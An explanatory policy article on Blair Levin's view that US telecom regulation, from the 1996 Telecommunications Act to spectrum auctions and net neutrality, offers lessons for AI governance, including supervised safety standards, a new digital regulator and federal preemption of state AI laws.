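# Blair Levin on regulating AI: lessons from telecom policy

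## Who is Blair Levin, and what does he take from telecom regulation?

Blair Levin is an American policy analyst who has worked on communications regulation since the early 1990s, first in government and now mostly for investors. He was chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, wireless, cable, broadcasting and satellite services, when the agency implemented the Telecommunications Act of 1996 (the 1996 Act). He later led the 2010 National Broadband Plan, which covered how to extend and use fast internet service. In recent articles and interviews, he has argued that this history holds lessons for governing artificial intelligence.

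Levin was a partner in a North Carolina law firm before serving as chief of staff to FCC chairman Reed Hundt from December 1993 to October 1997, according to Brookings. After eight years as an analyst at the brokerages Legg Mason and Stifel Nicolaus, he returned to the FCC in 2009 to work on the broadband plan and left in 2010. He is now a policy analyst at New Street Research, which sells research on telecom and technology companies to investors.

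Levin has held nonresident posts at two think tanks. Brookings says he was a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings Metro, its program on cities, not at its Center for Technology Innovation, and gives no end date. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) lists him in a nonresident post in its Strategic Technologies Program. Its profile still describes the Brookings post as current, so the two probably overlapped. By the start of 2026, the host of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *2026 Predictions with Blair Levin* (2026) was introducing him with the CSIS title.

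He also advises private and public companies in telecom and technology, according to his profile at ITIF, a technology think tank on whose board he sits. His notes to investors now cover AI, including one on the limits of the FCC's power over state AI laws, which Communications Daily reported on in *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI* (August 2025).

### The bargain of 1996

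For most of the twentieth century, AT&T dominated both local and long-distance telephone service in the United States. An antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. AT&T kept long distance, where MCI and Sprint competed with it, and seven regional companies, the Baby Bells, took over the local lines into homes and offices. The settlement barred the Baby Bells from long distance and several other businesses unless a federal judge, Harold Greene, granted an exception. The Baby Bells filed thousands of waiver requests, according to Mark Jamison (2026) in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, a collection he edited for the American Enterprise Institute. They also lobbied Congress to lift the restrictions.

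Congress let the Baby Bells enter long distance, video and other markets on the condition that they open their local networks to rivals. Levin describes this deal in *Beyond Preemption*, a conversation with the policy analyst Adam Thierer that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published. A 14-item checklist spelled out what the companies had to do before they could sell long distance. Congress gave the FCC power over many of the terms because it expected state regulators to favor the local company.

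The statute required the FCC to write 110 sets of rules by Levin's count, or more than 80 by the count in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act's Legacy Remains Unfinished*. Levin says he and his colleagues leaned toward the new entrants where the text was ambiguous, because their biggest fear was that the Baby Bells would dominate everything.

Thirty years later, Levin thinks two decisions about a wholesale fee mattered more than this central bargain.

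### The price of finishing a call

A terminating access charge was the fee a local telephone company charged another company for completing a call on its network. When someone with a mobile phone called a house in 1995, the wireless carrier could take the call only as far as the local company's switch. The local company could charge almost whatever it wanted to complete the call, because only it had a wire into the house. Levin thinks that about 98 percent of voice calls then ended on a landline.

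Making both sides pay the same fee did not solve the problem. The FCC explained in *Interconnection Between Local Exchange Carriers and Commercial Mobile Radio Service Providers* (1996), a notice of proposed rules, that cellular customers usually paid for incoming calls and so were reluctant to give out their numbers. Far more calls therefore went from mobile phones to landlines than the other way, so with a high fee in both directions, the local company still collected much more than it paid.

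In *Telecom Then, AI Now*, a March 2026 interview from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, Levin puts the fee at about 15 cents a minute. At that rate, a wireless carrier would pay $75 a month in fees alone for a customer who spent 500 minutes talking to people on landlines. He says carrying those minutes added nothing to the local company's costs.

Records from the time support Levin's argument better than they support his figure. RCR Wireless, a trade paper, reported in August 1996 that wireless carriers had been paying 3 to 5 cents on average. Levin may be remembering a different fee, since he uses one name for both access charges, which applied to long-distance calls, and "reciprocal compensation", which applied to local calls. The FCC had separate rules for the two, as it set out in 2005.

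His figure of zero is more accurate. Supporters of a zero fee told the FCC that completing a call cost a local company about 0.2 cents a minute on average, though calls at busy hours cost more because they forced the company to add capacity. The studies the agency cited in the Federal Register (1996) estimated the cost at 0.18 to 1.5 cents a minute. Even at the top of that range, 500 minutes would have cost the local company $7.50.

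In December 1995, the FCC first proposed that local phone companies and wireless carriers charge each other nothing. The order it adopted on August 1, 1996 instead allowed fees but required them to be based on cost, and it gave states that had not done their own cost studies a default range of 0.2 to 0.4 cents a minute. It also barred local companies from billing wireless carriers for calls that landline customers had placed. Tom Wheeler, who then ran the wireless industry's trade association and later chaired the FCC, predicted that fees would fall 90 percent, according to RCR Wireless' *INTERCONNECT FEES TO DROP DRASTICALLY*.

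Carriers did not see all of that at once. Local companies and state regulators went to court, and a federal appeals court did not confirm the FCC's pricing power over wireless calls until July 1997. More than a year later, RCR Wireless (1998) reported that the fees local companies had been negotiating since the ruling averaged about 3.5 cents a minute, within the old range.

| Figure | Fee per minute | Fees on 500 minutes |
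|---|---|---|
| Levin's recollection, 2026 | 15 cents | $75 |
| Average before the order (RCR Wireless) | 3 to 5 cents | $15 to $25 |
| FCC default range, August 1996 (RCR Wireless) | 0.2 to 0.4 cents | $1 to $2 |
| Fees in negotiation, 1998 (RCR Wireless) | about 3.5 cents | $17.50 |

Levin says that AT&T's wireless arm announced its One Rate plan, with 500 minutes at a much lower price, immediately after the FCC acted, and that the mobile phone then went from a luxury to a mass-market product. The fee was probably only part of the reason. The trade association estimated that wireless carriers paid local companies $1 billion in 1995. That comes to about $40 for each of the roughly 25 million cellular subscribers the FCC reported for early that year, or a little over $3 a month, which is too little to explain why mobile service was so expensive. Hundt, in Jamison's collection, blames the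 two cellular companies in each market, which kept their prices high and charged extra for roaming. He credits competition from new carriers for the bundles of minutes that followed. The fee did make large bundles hard to sell, because at 4 cents a minute, a 500-minute plan carried up to $20 in wholesale costs before the carrier's own costs.

Levin makes the same argument about dial-up internet, where it is stronger. In the mid-1990s a home computer got online by phoning an internet provider's local number, and the line could stay open for hours. The Baby Bells wanted to charge for that time, but the FCC refused to let them. In December 1996 AOL began offering unlimited access for $19.95 a month. A fee of one cent a minute would have used up the whole subscription after 33 hours online, so no provider could have offered heavy users a flat price for long.

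The Baby Bells had support in Congress, but Levin recalls that AOL's chief, Steve Case, perhaps with some prompting from the FCC, started a campaign that produced about 400,000 emails and made it politically easier for the agency to refuse them. The FCC had laid the groundwork before Levin's time there. Jamison writes that in proceedings from the 1960s to the early 1990s, the agency left data services unregulated and required telephone companies to offer them over open lines. Levin and Hundt maintained that position when it came under pressure.

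### Auctions, phone numbers and cable channels

Cheap call completion would have done less good if there had been only two wireless carriers. Levin says the FCC and the Justice Department made a huge mistake in the early 1980s by assuming there would be enough business for only two. He is also critical of the hearings the FCC once used to choose among license applicants. Favored applicants won, he says, and then resold the licenses, which delayed the companies that would actually build networks by five to ten years.

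Congress authorized spectrum auctions in 1993, and Hundt wanted to hold them quickly. Signing up someone who has no mobile phone is easier than taking a customer from a competitor, so every month of delay helped the incumbents. Levin remembers there being 10 to 20 million subscribers at the time. Based on FCC figures, that range seems right for early 1994 and somewhat low for that December, when the main auction opened.

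Levin says the design of an auction determines whether the airwaves simply go to whoever is richest, as progressive friends have told him they do. The FCC capped how much spectrum one company could buy in a market and, by Hundt's account, sold enough for five to seven competitors. Eighteen bidders won 99 licenses for about $7 billion. The design could not keep that many firms in business, and Levin thinks the market has since shrunk too far. He would rather have four national carriers than three.

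Number portability, the right to keep a phone number when changing carriers, removed another obstacle to switching. Levin argues that if the carrier owned the number, most customers would put up with bad service rather than lose it. Wheeler lobbied against the rule for the industry, arguing that it was far too complicated, and later told Levin that it was the rule he felt worst about.

Cable is the oddest of Levin's examples. In the early 1990s the big cable operators owned stakes in the channels they carried, and John Malone's company, TCI, withheld channels such as CNN and BET from satellite broadcasters. Under the Cable Act of 1992 the FCC made operators like TCI sell those channels to satellite companies on equal terms, and satellite television grew quickly. By Levin's account, cable executives saw that satellite would beat them within ten years, looked for another business and found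 broadband. That gave telephone companies a rival in internet access. DSL, a faster technology, had been available to the telephone companies since the 1980s, but they preferred to sell second phone lines for dial-up.

Levin calls this one of the great accidents of policy. Hundt instead says that the FCC's cable price rules gave operators a reason to add channels, and that the capacity they built for television later carried the internet. Thierer credits satellite's growth partly to federal limits on state and local rules about dishes. All of these explanations may be partly true, but regulators can learn little about how to regulate deliberately from a good result that nobody intended.

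### The rule and its hardest case

The rule Levin takes from telecom regulation is fairly narrow. When a company controls a bottleneck that everyone else has to use, he thinks regulators should stop it from carrying that control into the next market. The Baby Bells, he says, wanted to be "paid for history, not for innovation". He adds that regulators will always get some things wrong and need enough expertise to notice and correct their mistakes, which is one reason he wants a specialist digital regulator for AI. In Fierce Network's *'America used to build the future'*, he calls the results of his own broadband plan "a mixed bag". He also says that he and Hundt used to meet with free-market critics, including Thierer. By his account, they seldom took the critics' advice, but the critics kept them from doing stupider things.

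Both ideas ran into trouble over the forced sharing of local networks. The FCC let newcomers enter the local telephone market by building their own network, leasing parts of the incumbent's, or reselling its service. To price each leased part, the agency used a formula called total element long-run incremental cost, which Levin credits to FCC economist Michael Katz. The formula based the price on what it would cost to provide that part in future and ignored what the incumbent had originally spent. If a line had cost $1,000 to install but an efficient company could now supply it for $600, the rent would reflect the $600, and the incumbent would have to recover the other $400 elsewhere or lose it.

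The FCC had already warned in its notice on wireless fees that too high a price for using a network effectively shuts rivals out, while too low a price gives them no reason to build anything themselves. With call completion, a small error by the agency mattered little because the true cost was a fraction of a cent. Here the sums were large and the costs were open to dispute.

Years of litigation followed. Thierer, in Jamison's collection, counts 1,575 pages in three of the FCC's sharing orders, from 1996, 1999 and 2003. Jamison notes that companies that relied on leased networks often grew fast and then disappeared. They sold much the same service as the incumbent over the same wires, and the court fights delayed their revenue.

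Levin concedes part of this. He said in March 2026 that he was not sure the FCC had got the pricing entirely right, though he noted that Congress had asked for it. He thinks the policy might have succeeded if a later chairman, Michael Powell, had not ended it in 2004 or 2005, after which the Baby Bells bought the long-distance companies. This history is awkward for someone who values course correction, because by his own account the experiment stopped after about eight years, when new leadership arrived, while customers were moving to mobile phones and broadband anyway.

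### Acting or holding back

Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, worked on the 1996 Act as an analyst at the Heritage Foundation. He thinks the best thing about the Act was that it aimed most of its rules at telephones, cable and broadcasting, which let the internet and computing develop with few of them. He also gives much of the credit to Section 230, the provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Jamison agrees on the main point. He sees competition as a way to discover what customers want, which regulators cannot design in advance, and he thinks the largest gains came when Congress removed the legal barriers between local service, long distance and video. His clearest example is mobile service, which he says the Act left largely unregulated.

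In the conversation with Thierer, Levin replied by pointing to the internet: "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it." Dial-up providers could choose their own services and prices only because the FCC had restricted what the telephone company could charge.

The record on mobile service favors Levin. The FCC left retail prices alone, which Hundt says was a deliberate choice, but it also capped spectrum holdings and set rules for what a landline company could charge to complete a call. The freedom Jamison admires therefore depended on some firm regulation. Even Thierer told Levin that he and the FCC had done "wonderful work" in opening the wireless market. But Jamison and Thierer have the stronger argument on network sharing. The FCC seems to have done best when it set simple limits on what an incumbent could charge or buy, and worst when it had to work out the terms of a rival's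 whole business. John Mayo, an economist who also contributed to Jamison's volume, points out that the effects of the 1996 Act are difficult to isolate because it coincided with the rise of the internet and mobile phones.

### From phone lines to AI

Applying Levin's rule to AI requires finding a company in a position like that of the Baby Bells. Wheeler, writing alone in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), bases the comparison on control of essential facilities. He argues that technology moves too fast for policymakers to define its specifics, so they should watch how its owners behave. The most likely essential facilities in AI are cloud computing, advanced chips and the most capable models. A start-up that sells a legal or medical product built on another company's model, in another company's data center, depends on suppliers that may also compete with it. Its position is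 close to that of a wireless carrier in 1995, which had to pay a potential rival to complete its calls.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects. A caller in 1995 had one route to a given house, while a developer who dislikes one cloud or model can usually switch to another, at some expense, or run a model that is free to download. The FCC could push the fee for completing a call close to zero because one more call cost almost nothing. Every answer from an AI model uses electricity and time on expensive chips, so a regulator setting the price of access would have to determine what those really cost. Arguments over the same question bogged down network sharing.

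## What kind of agency does Levin want for AI?

In the spring of 2023, nobody knew which governments would set the rules for AI. In their Harvard Business Review article *Who Is Going to Regulate AI?* (2023), Levin and Larry Downes, an author on technology and business, described governments competing to lead on regulation and so to shape how the technology would grow.

That May, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft supported a new agency, while Google's Sundar Pichai agreed to develop a voluntary "AI Pact" with the European Union, as Wheeler recounts in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Senator Richard Durbin thought it historic that large corporations had come to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them."

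Levin has since made two proposals. He and Wheeler published a way of writing AI safety rules in 2024, and he has proposed a new federal agency in interviews and on panels. The two ideas fit together, although he has presented them separately.

### Supervised standards

In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Levin and Wheeler note that few people outside the AI companies can tell where the risks are, so the companies have to help write the safety rules. But a company that does less on safety can make more money while any harm falls on the public, so Levin and Wheeler expect a "race to the bottom" unless the same enforceable rules apply to every company.

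They give two reasons why a voluntary code would not prevent this. Such a code protects the public only as well as its least careful participant does, and nobody can punish a company for breaking it. Their example is the Rome Call for AI Ethics of 2020, whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican. They commend it but think self-regulation of this kind too often falls short. The point about the least careful participant comes from cybersecurity, where one unprotected computer can let an intruder into a whole network. It applies most clearly to AI models that anyone can download and alter, though an enforceable standard would be hard to apply to those too.

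Levin and Wheeler would replace voluntary codes with supervised standards, which an industry drafts and a government agency makes enforceable. Once a problem is identified, companies and civil society groups come together to write a standard. They revise it as the technology changes, much as the mobile industry moved from 1G to 5G. The market should reward companies that exceed the minimum. Continuing audits check compliance, and companies that don't comply face penalties.

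Levin and Wheeler connect written standards to the duty of care, a common-law principle that anyone who provides a good or service must anticipate the harm it could cause and try to limit it. The duty is vague on its own, and courts usually work out what it required after someone has been hurt. With a written standard, companies know in advance what the duty requires. Levin and Wheeler point to medicine, where the American Medical Association sets standards and courts consider whether a doctor followed them when deciding liability.

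Their closest precedents are in finance and electricity. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates parts of the financial industry through a code that the industry developed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-led group under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, writes policies to prevent blackouts. This approach is harder to apply to AI because researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, while power engineers can say fairly precisely what keeps a grid running.

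The following example of how the process might work is invented, including its numbers, and goes into more detail than Levin and Wheeler do. Suppose the regulator's staff learn that new AI models can break into hospital computer systems. They call in AI developers, hospitals, security researchers and patient groups to draft a test. The draft requires developers to run 200 attempted break-ins on a copy of a hospital network before releasing a model, and to hold the model back if more than 10 succeed. The regulator publishes the draft for comment. Security researchers say 10 is too lenient, so the regulator lowers the limit to 6 and makes the test mandatory.

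One developer goes further and lets an outside laboratory repeat the test every three months. This earns it a higher safety rating, which hospitals and their insurers look for when choosing a product. Another developer reports only 4 successful break-ins, but an auditor reruns the test and counts 15. The regulator fines the company and orders it to withdraw the model from hospitals until it passes. A year later every new model passes easily, so the group meets again to write a harder test.

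### Letting competitors cooperate

The drafting meeting in this example might break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing on what they will sell. When Levin and Wheeler wrote, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department were already investigating deals and collaborations involving AI companies. They wanted those investigations to continue, but they also wanted the government to make clear that companies may cooperate on safety if they do not share information about prices or business plans.

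The government had done something similar for cybersecurity. After legislation stalled in Congress, President Obama signed an executive order in 2013 that called for voluntary partnerships between government and industry. Lawyers had been warning companies that sharing information about cyber threats with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that this was highly unlikely, because the information was technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement was not binding, but companies could learn from it how the two agencies would judge such sharing.

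Safety standards raise a more difficult question because an agreement to hold back any model that fails a test changes what companies sell, while warning a competitor about a computer virus does not. Levin and Wheeler say that safety collaboration should not affect output. A statement like the one from 2014 could cover joint research on how to test models, but a rule about which models companies may release would probably have to come from a regulator with authority from Congress.

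### The voluntary accord of 2026

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord on September 29, 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

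The outside audits are a real step toward what Levin and Wheeler proposed in 2024. But the accord has both weaknesses they saw in voluntary codes. Only six companies signed it, and a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise faces no legal penalty. The auditors also have no common standard to apply. Wheeler, writing alone in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The signatories did acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

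### A new agency in place of the FCC

The 2024 article does not name the agency that would supervise the standards. Levin proposed one in the conversation with Thierer that a16z published, apparently in late 2025. He would abolish the FCC, which he thinks has outlived its usefulness, and create a digital regulator with the power to make rules. The FCC's work on spectrum would go to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department.

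Levin wants such an agency mainly because the government lacks people who understand AI and have no partisan stake in it. While Congress was writing the 1996 Act, he and his FCC colleagues spent a lot of time explaining to members what problems a particular wording would cause. He does not see anyone doing that for AI. Expertise also helped the FCC stand up to the telephone companies, which had more resources. Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that the agency was "outgunned in some ways" but had brilliant economists, Michael Katz and then Joseph Farrell, who could make the necessary arguments.

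He also told Thierer that it is very difficult for Congress to write something that will last more than a year, so he would rather leave the rules to an agency.

Levin was blunter at a conference in February 2026, where he called the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and said, "You actually need another agency," according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026). He and the other panelists accepted that the FCC or the FTC might be able to do the job but thought a narrower agency would protect consumers better.

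The following month, however, he said that the FCC should be the most sophisticated agency on AI and should open a series of proceedings about it. He told Fierce Network that the agency could play a valuable role. These views are compatible if the FCC is a stopgap, since it can start asking questions now, while only Congress can create a new agency. Levin was not sure, for example, that the FCC was the right agency to protect children from AI, but he wanted it to look into this because no one else seemed to be doing so. Still, if the FCC did build expertise on AI, the case for abolishing it would be weaker.

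### Would another agency help?

Thierer objects that the federal government already has 411 agencies and should make better use of them. He points to bills that would give more authority to the Commerce Department and its center for AI standards, which began as President Biden's AI Safety Institute. Levin replies that the existing expertise is scattered and has no mandate from Congress.

One of those bills could supply a mandate, which would meet part of Levin's objection. Thierer is open to some federal regulation of AI safety and transparency, so he and Levin disagree partly about where to put the staff. A new agency would need a statute, leaders, employees and a first set of rules before it could do much, and AI models would keep changing in the meantime. The Commerce center could probably start sooner, but its staff would work in a department that also promotes American business, which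 might make it harder for them to act against a leading AI company.

A bigger risk is that the industry would capture the regulator. One of Levin's favorite lobbyists told him that all he wanted was "a level playing field where my team gets to run downhill." According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, rules that Big Tech writes without outside input are unlikely to be the right ones.

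Large companies could benefit from a strict standard. If each of the 200 hospital tests cost $5,000, a developer would have to spend $1 million before releasing a model. A large company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Levin and Wheeler want civil society groups to take part, which would help if those groups could pay for their own technical staff. The article does not say where that money would come from. The regulator would also need staff who could run the tests, or it would have to trust the companies' results.

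### What would the courts allow?

Levin's FCC had considerable freedom to interpret the law. Justice Antonin Scalia called the 1996 Act "a model of ambiguity", and under Chevron deference courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Savage, Seiver and colleagues (2024) explain in *How SCOTUS Chevron Ruling Could Affect Agencies* that judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Levin and Wheeler's article, published ten days after the ruling, does not discuss it.

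Levin had already commented on the Supreme Court's Chevron decision in a note to investors, which Communications Daily's *Chevron Decision Has Significance for 6th Circuit Net Neutrality Case* (2024) quoted. He thought that everything some in the industry wanted from the FCC would take longer and be less likely to last, and he expected regulatory power to shift to the states. He had given a similar warning after the Court limited the Environmental Protection Agency's powers in 2022. Next TV's *Supreme Court Deals Blow to Net Neutrality Rule Fans* reports that he told internet providers that ruling could leave them facing state rules.

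The FCC's net neutrality rules, which limited how internet providers could treat traffic on their networks, show what has changed. The agency had reversed its classification of broadband several times as administrations changed. At first Levin was unsure what *Loper Bright* would mean for the latest version of the rules. AEI's *Assessing the Rosenworcel Era* later reported that he thought they were unlikely to survive. A federal appeals court set them aside because it thought the FCC had misread the statute, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*.

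This makes it harder for an agency to change its reading of an old law. But Congress can still give an agency the power to make and revise rules if it does so clearly. Isaiah McKinney of the Pacific Legal Foundation told Communications Daily that lawmakers would now have to be more explicit. Sean Donahue, an appellate lawyer, said deference still matters when an agency stays within the power Congress has delegated, although he was unsure how the Court would define delegation.

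The wording of an AI statute would therefore matter a great deal. If Congress said only that AI models must be "reasonably safe" and a company challenged the hospital test, a judge would decide what "reasonably safe" meant. If Congress instead told the agency to set tests for cyberattack risk and update them every year, the judge would mainly decide whether the hospital test fell within those instructions.

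The plan could work even if Levin is right to doubt that Congress can keep up with AI, because Congress would not have to design the test. It would still have to agree on which risks the agency should cover and what the agency could do about them. Congress avoided many such choices in 1996. Levin recalls a senator telling Hundt that Congress had put in everything one side wanted, followed by everything the other side wanted.

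Penalties are another problem. Levin (2026), in *The "Particular Dangers" of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, describes a recent Supreme Court case in which AT&T and Verizon challenged the FCC's enforcement orders. The companies lost, but during the case the FCC said that its orders were not binding and that the Justice Department would have to go to court to enforce them. If a digital regulator had only those powers, the developer that misreported its hospital tests could refuse to pay a fine until the government sued.

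### Independence from the president

Levin wants regulators who don't take a partisan view of AI. The law once protected members of some agencies from political pressure. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to stop the president from firing FTC commissioners without a reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2026, Levin said the Court was likely to overturn that decision. He thought overturning it would be very bad for business because the FCC would become like another arm of the White House.

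The Court overturned it on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Broadband Breakfast's *Communications Act Could Give FCC Commissioners Firmer Legal Footing Than Slaughter* (2026) discusses the ruling's effect on the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the president must be able to remove any officer who exercises executive power, according to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*. On the same day, the Court blocked Trump's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, which kept the central bank independent (Holland & Knight, 2026).

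Levin expects agencies to become less open and rely less on expert analysis, and he expects politically connected lobbyists to gain influence over agency staff. These changes would make capture of a digital regulator more likely. He argues that the FCC may have a claim to more protection than the FTC, because the Communications Act limits how many commissioners can come from one party and because a president with full control of broadcast licenses could use them to suppress critical news coverage. He admits that this argument is unlikely to win in court. It would probably be even weaker for an agency that tested AI models and had no power over broadcasters.

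Levin's plan to move spectrum to the NTIA also looks risky, because it would put spectrum in a cabinet department, where the president already had more direct control than at the FCC. In March 2026 Levin worried that a president could take away Verizon's spectrum because its executives had given money to the other party.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and has proposed his own digital agency, is less worried in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (2026). He points out that presidents could already choose each commission's chair, who sets its priorities. The FCC swung between deregulation and stricter rules for decades while *Humphrey's Executor* was still in force. MacCarthy would still give a digital agency five members, with no more than three from one party. The president could fire any of them, but firing too many would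 leave the agency without enough members to act.

MacCarthy is probably right that the general direction of policy will change less than critics fear. But he accepts that the president now has more power over specific decisions, which matter a lot when an agency can keep a product off the market. Presidents could already appoint a chair who wants an easier hospital test. Now the president could also fire commissioners who vote against a particular company. Members from the other party could not prevent that while in the minority, but they could publish a dissent. Levin says such dissents often give courts a template for overturning the majority's decision.

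## Should Washington or the states make the rules for AI?

The digital regulator Levin proposes does not exist, and in the meantime states have been writing their own AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to stop them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law. Levin relied heavily on preemption in the 1990s, but he opposes this attempt.

### Preemption in the 1996 Act

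Section 253 of the 1996 Act barred states and cities from imposing rules that prohibited any company from offering telecommunications service or had that effect. A state could no longer, for example, give one company the exclusive right to sell local phone service. States could still protect consumers and public safety if their rules treated all competitors alike. The FCC decided how to calculate prices for access to the Baby Bells' networks, and state regulators applied its method.

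Section 704 left more power with local governments, which kept control over where wireless towers could go but could not use it to shut a carrier out altogether. Thierer, who worked on wireless and satellite language with Senate offices, told Levin in the a16z conversation that lines undercutting national authority kept being added alongside lines asserting it. He recalls senators discussing a rule that would make satellite dishes up to the size of a pizza a national matter and leave bigger ones to the states. He had more sympathy for such compromises at the time, but now thinks they caused years of disputes over antennas and city-owned broadband and mainly benefited the larger companies.

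By Levin's account, his FCC usually favored preemption where the statute was ambiguous. It shared Congress's distrust of state regulators, because the Baby Bells employed many people in each state and had political influence there. In March 2026 he told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that a conservative who had criticized the FCC in 1996 now praised it for preempting the states. Levin answered that Congress had done that. He is right that the power came from Congress, but the FCC usually chose to use it when the law left the choice open.

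### Replacing state rules or only blocking them

In 1996 Congress replaced state rules with a law that set terms for the new market. Levin told Thierer that Congress seemed to be refusing to make rules for AI while also forbidding the states to make any. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, similarly objected to Congress blocking state regulation without a "coherent regulatory scheme", according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

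Levin compared this with the FCC's position on net neutrality under Ajit Pai, its chairman in Trump's first term. In a 2018 order, the agency disclaimed most of its authority over broadband and repealed its rules against blocking or slowing traffic. The order also barred states from adopting those rules or stricter ones. Levin described the FCC's position as having no authority over broadband except to tell states that they couldn't regulate it. He said the court ruled that the FCC couldn't do that.

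In *Mozilla v. FCC* (October 2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but struck down the ban on state rules. The judges wrote that the agency "has not shown legal authority" for the ban, in a passage quoted in the Benton Institute's *US Court of Appeals Issues Net Neutrality Decision* (2019). The ruling left room for state laws like those California and Vermont had adopted in 2018, as Inside Global Tech's *Federal Appellate Court Largely Upholds FCC's Order Repealing Most Net Neutrality Rules* (2019) points out.

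The ruling was narrower than Levin's summary of it. According to a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, the court only stopped the FCC from blocking every such state law in advance. It did not decide whether a particular state law might conflict with the federal order. In 2022, a different appeals court refused to block California's law after internet providers challenged it.

Other judges have given more weight to a federal decision not to regulate. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* describes 2007 and 2018 rulings in which the Eighth Circuit found that state regulation conflicted with a "federal policy of nonregulation". Those cases concerned information services, the lightly regulated category where Pai's FCC put broadband.

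### Thierer's case for a national framework

Thierer replied that Congress can deliberately keep a field free of rules. Levin agreed that "Congress can, but the FCC can't." They therefore disagree about whether Congress should do it.

Thierer thinks Washington should, because of how the internet developed. Telephone companies had to deal with 50 state utility commissions, but no state had an internet bureau. The Clinton administration treated online commerce as a national and global matter, and the states, Thierer says, "weren't even in the car". He also cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and did not create a federal tax in their place.

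Levin says the states are leading on AI regulation. He counts more than a thousand bills and fears they will break up a national market, which would hurt small companies in particular. He wants Congress to assert authority over what he calls interstate algorithmic commerce, though he admits the phrase's meaning is debatable. He would prefer comprehensive federal preemption. If states keep a role on matters such as chatbots and algorithmic discrimination, he wants a standing federal body to make their rules consistent. He also wants Congress to protect AI as a technology for speech.

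Counting bills overstates the problem, because many never pass and some largely overlap. But Thierer is right that one state's law can affect the whole country. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so it may apply the strictest rule everywhere, including in states whose voters never chose it.

The main weakness of barring state AI laws without setting federal rules is that the gap would be slow to fill. If a new product began harming people a year after the ban, no state could pass a law in response, and Congress would have to pass another statute. Thierer himself calls Congress "fundamentally dysfunctional" and says it struggles to finish technology bills.

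### Levin's change of view

By March 2026, Levin was less attached to national rules than he had been in the 1990s. He said he had no unified theory of which rules should be federal and which should be state. He thought cybersecurity needed national standards, but on many other subjects he tended to agree with his host, Christopher Mitchell, who wanted more decisions made closer to home.

Levin said he trusts local people more because Minneapolis residents protected their neighbors during what he called "effectively a federal invasion", and because community broadband networks perform better on speed and other measures. Neither reason shows that a state legislature can write a good test for an AI model. Mitchell argued more usefully that when the evidence is unclear, Minnesota and Wisconsin can try different rules and everyone can learn from the results.

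Levin's original reason for preemption also looks weaker for AI. In the 1990s he feared that state regulators would side with the incumbents. This time companies have been asking Washington to override the states, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois law that requires audits, according to Beier and MacCarthy (2026) in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

Beier and MacCarthy propose a division somewhat like Levin's. They would give Washington sole authority over AI risks involving cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave consumer protection, local data privacy and liability for injuries to the states for now. The line would be hard to draw, because a state law that makes developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes would probably cover cyberattacks too.

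### The executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025. The order can't preempt state AI laws by itself, because the Constitution doesn't give the president that power and Congress hasn't delegated it, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains.

The order instead gave tasks to several agencies. The attorney general had to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law, among other grounds, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some money from BEAD, a federal broadband grant program. That condition may not hold up in court,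 because conditions on federal funds must be authorized by Congress and relate to the program's purpose, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

The FCC had to consider whether federal AI standards could preempt state laws. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to be "open-minded", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025). The agency had already asked that September whether state AI laws were effectively prohibiting wireline telephone service, as Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports. That wording comes from Section 253, and companies urged the FCC to use the section against state AI laws, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

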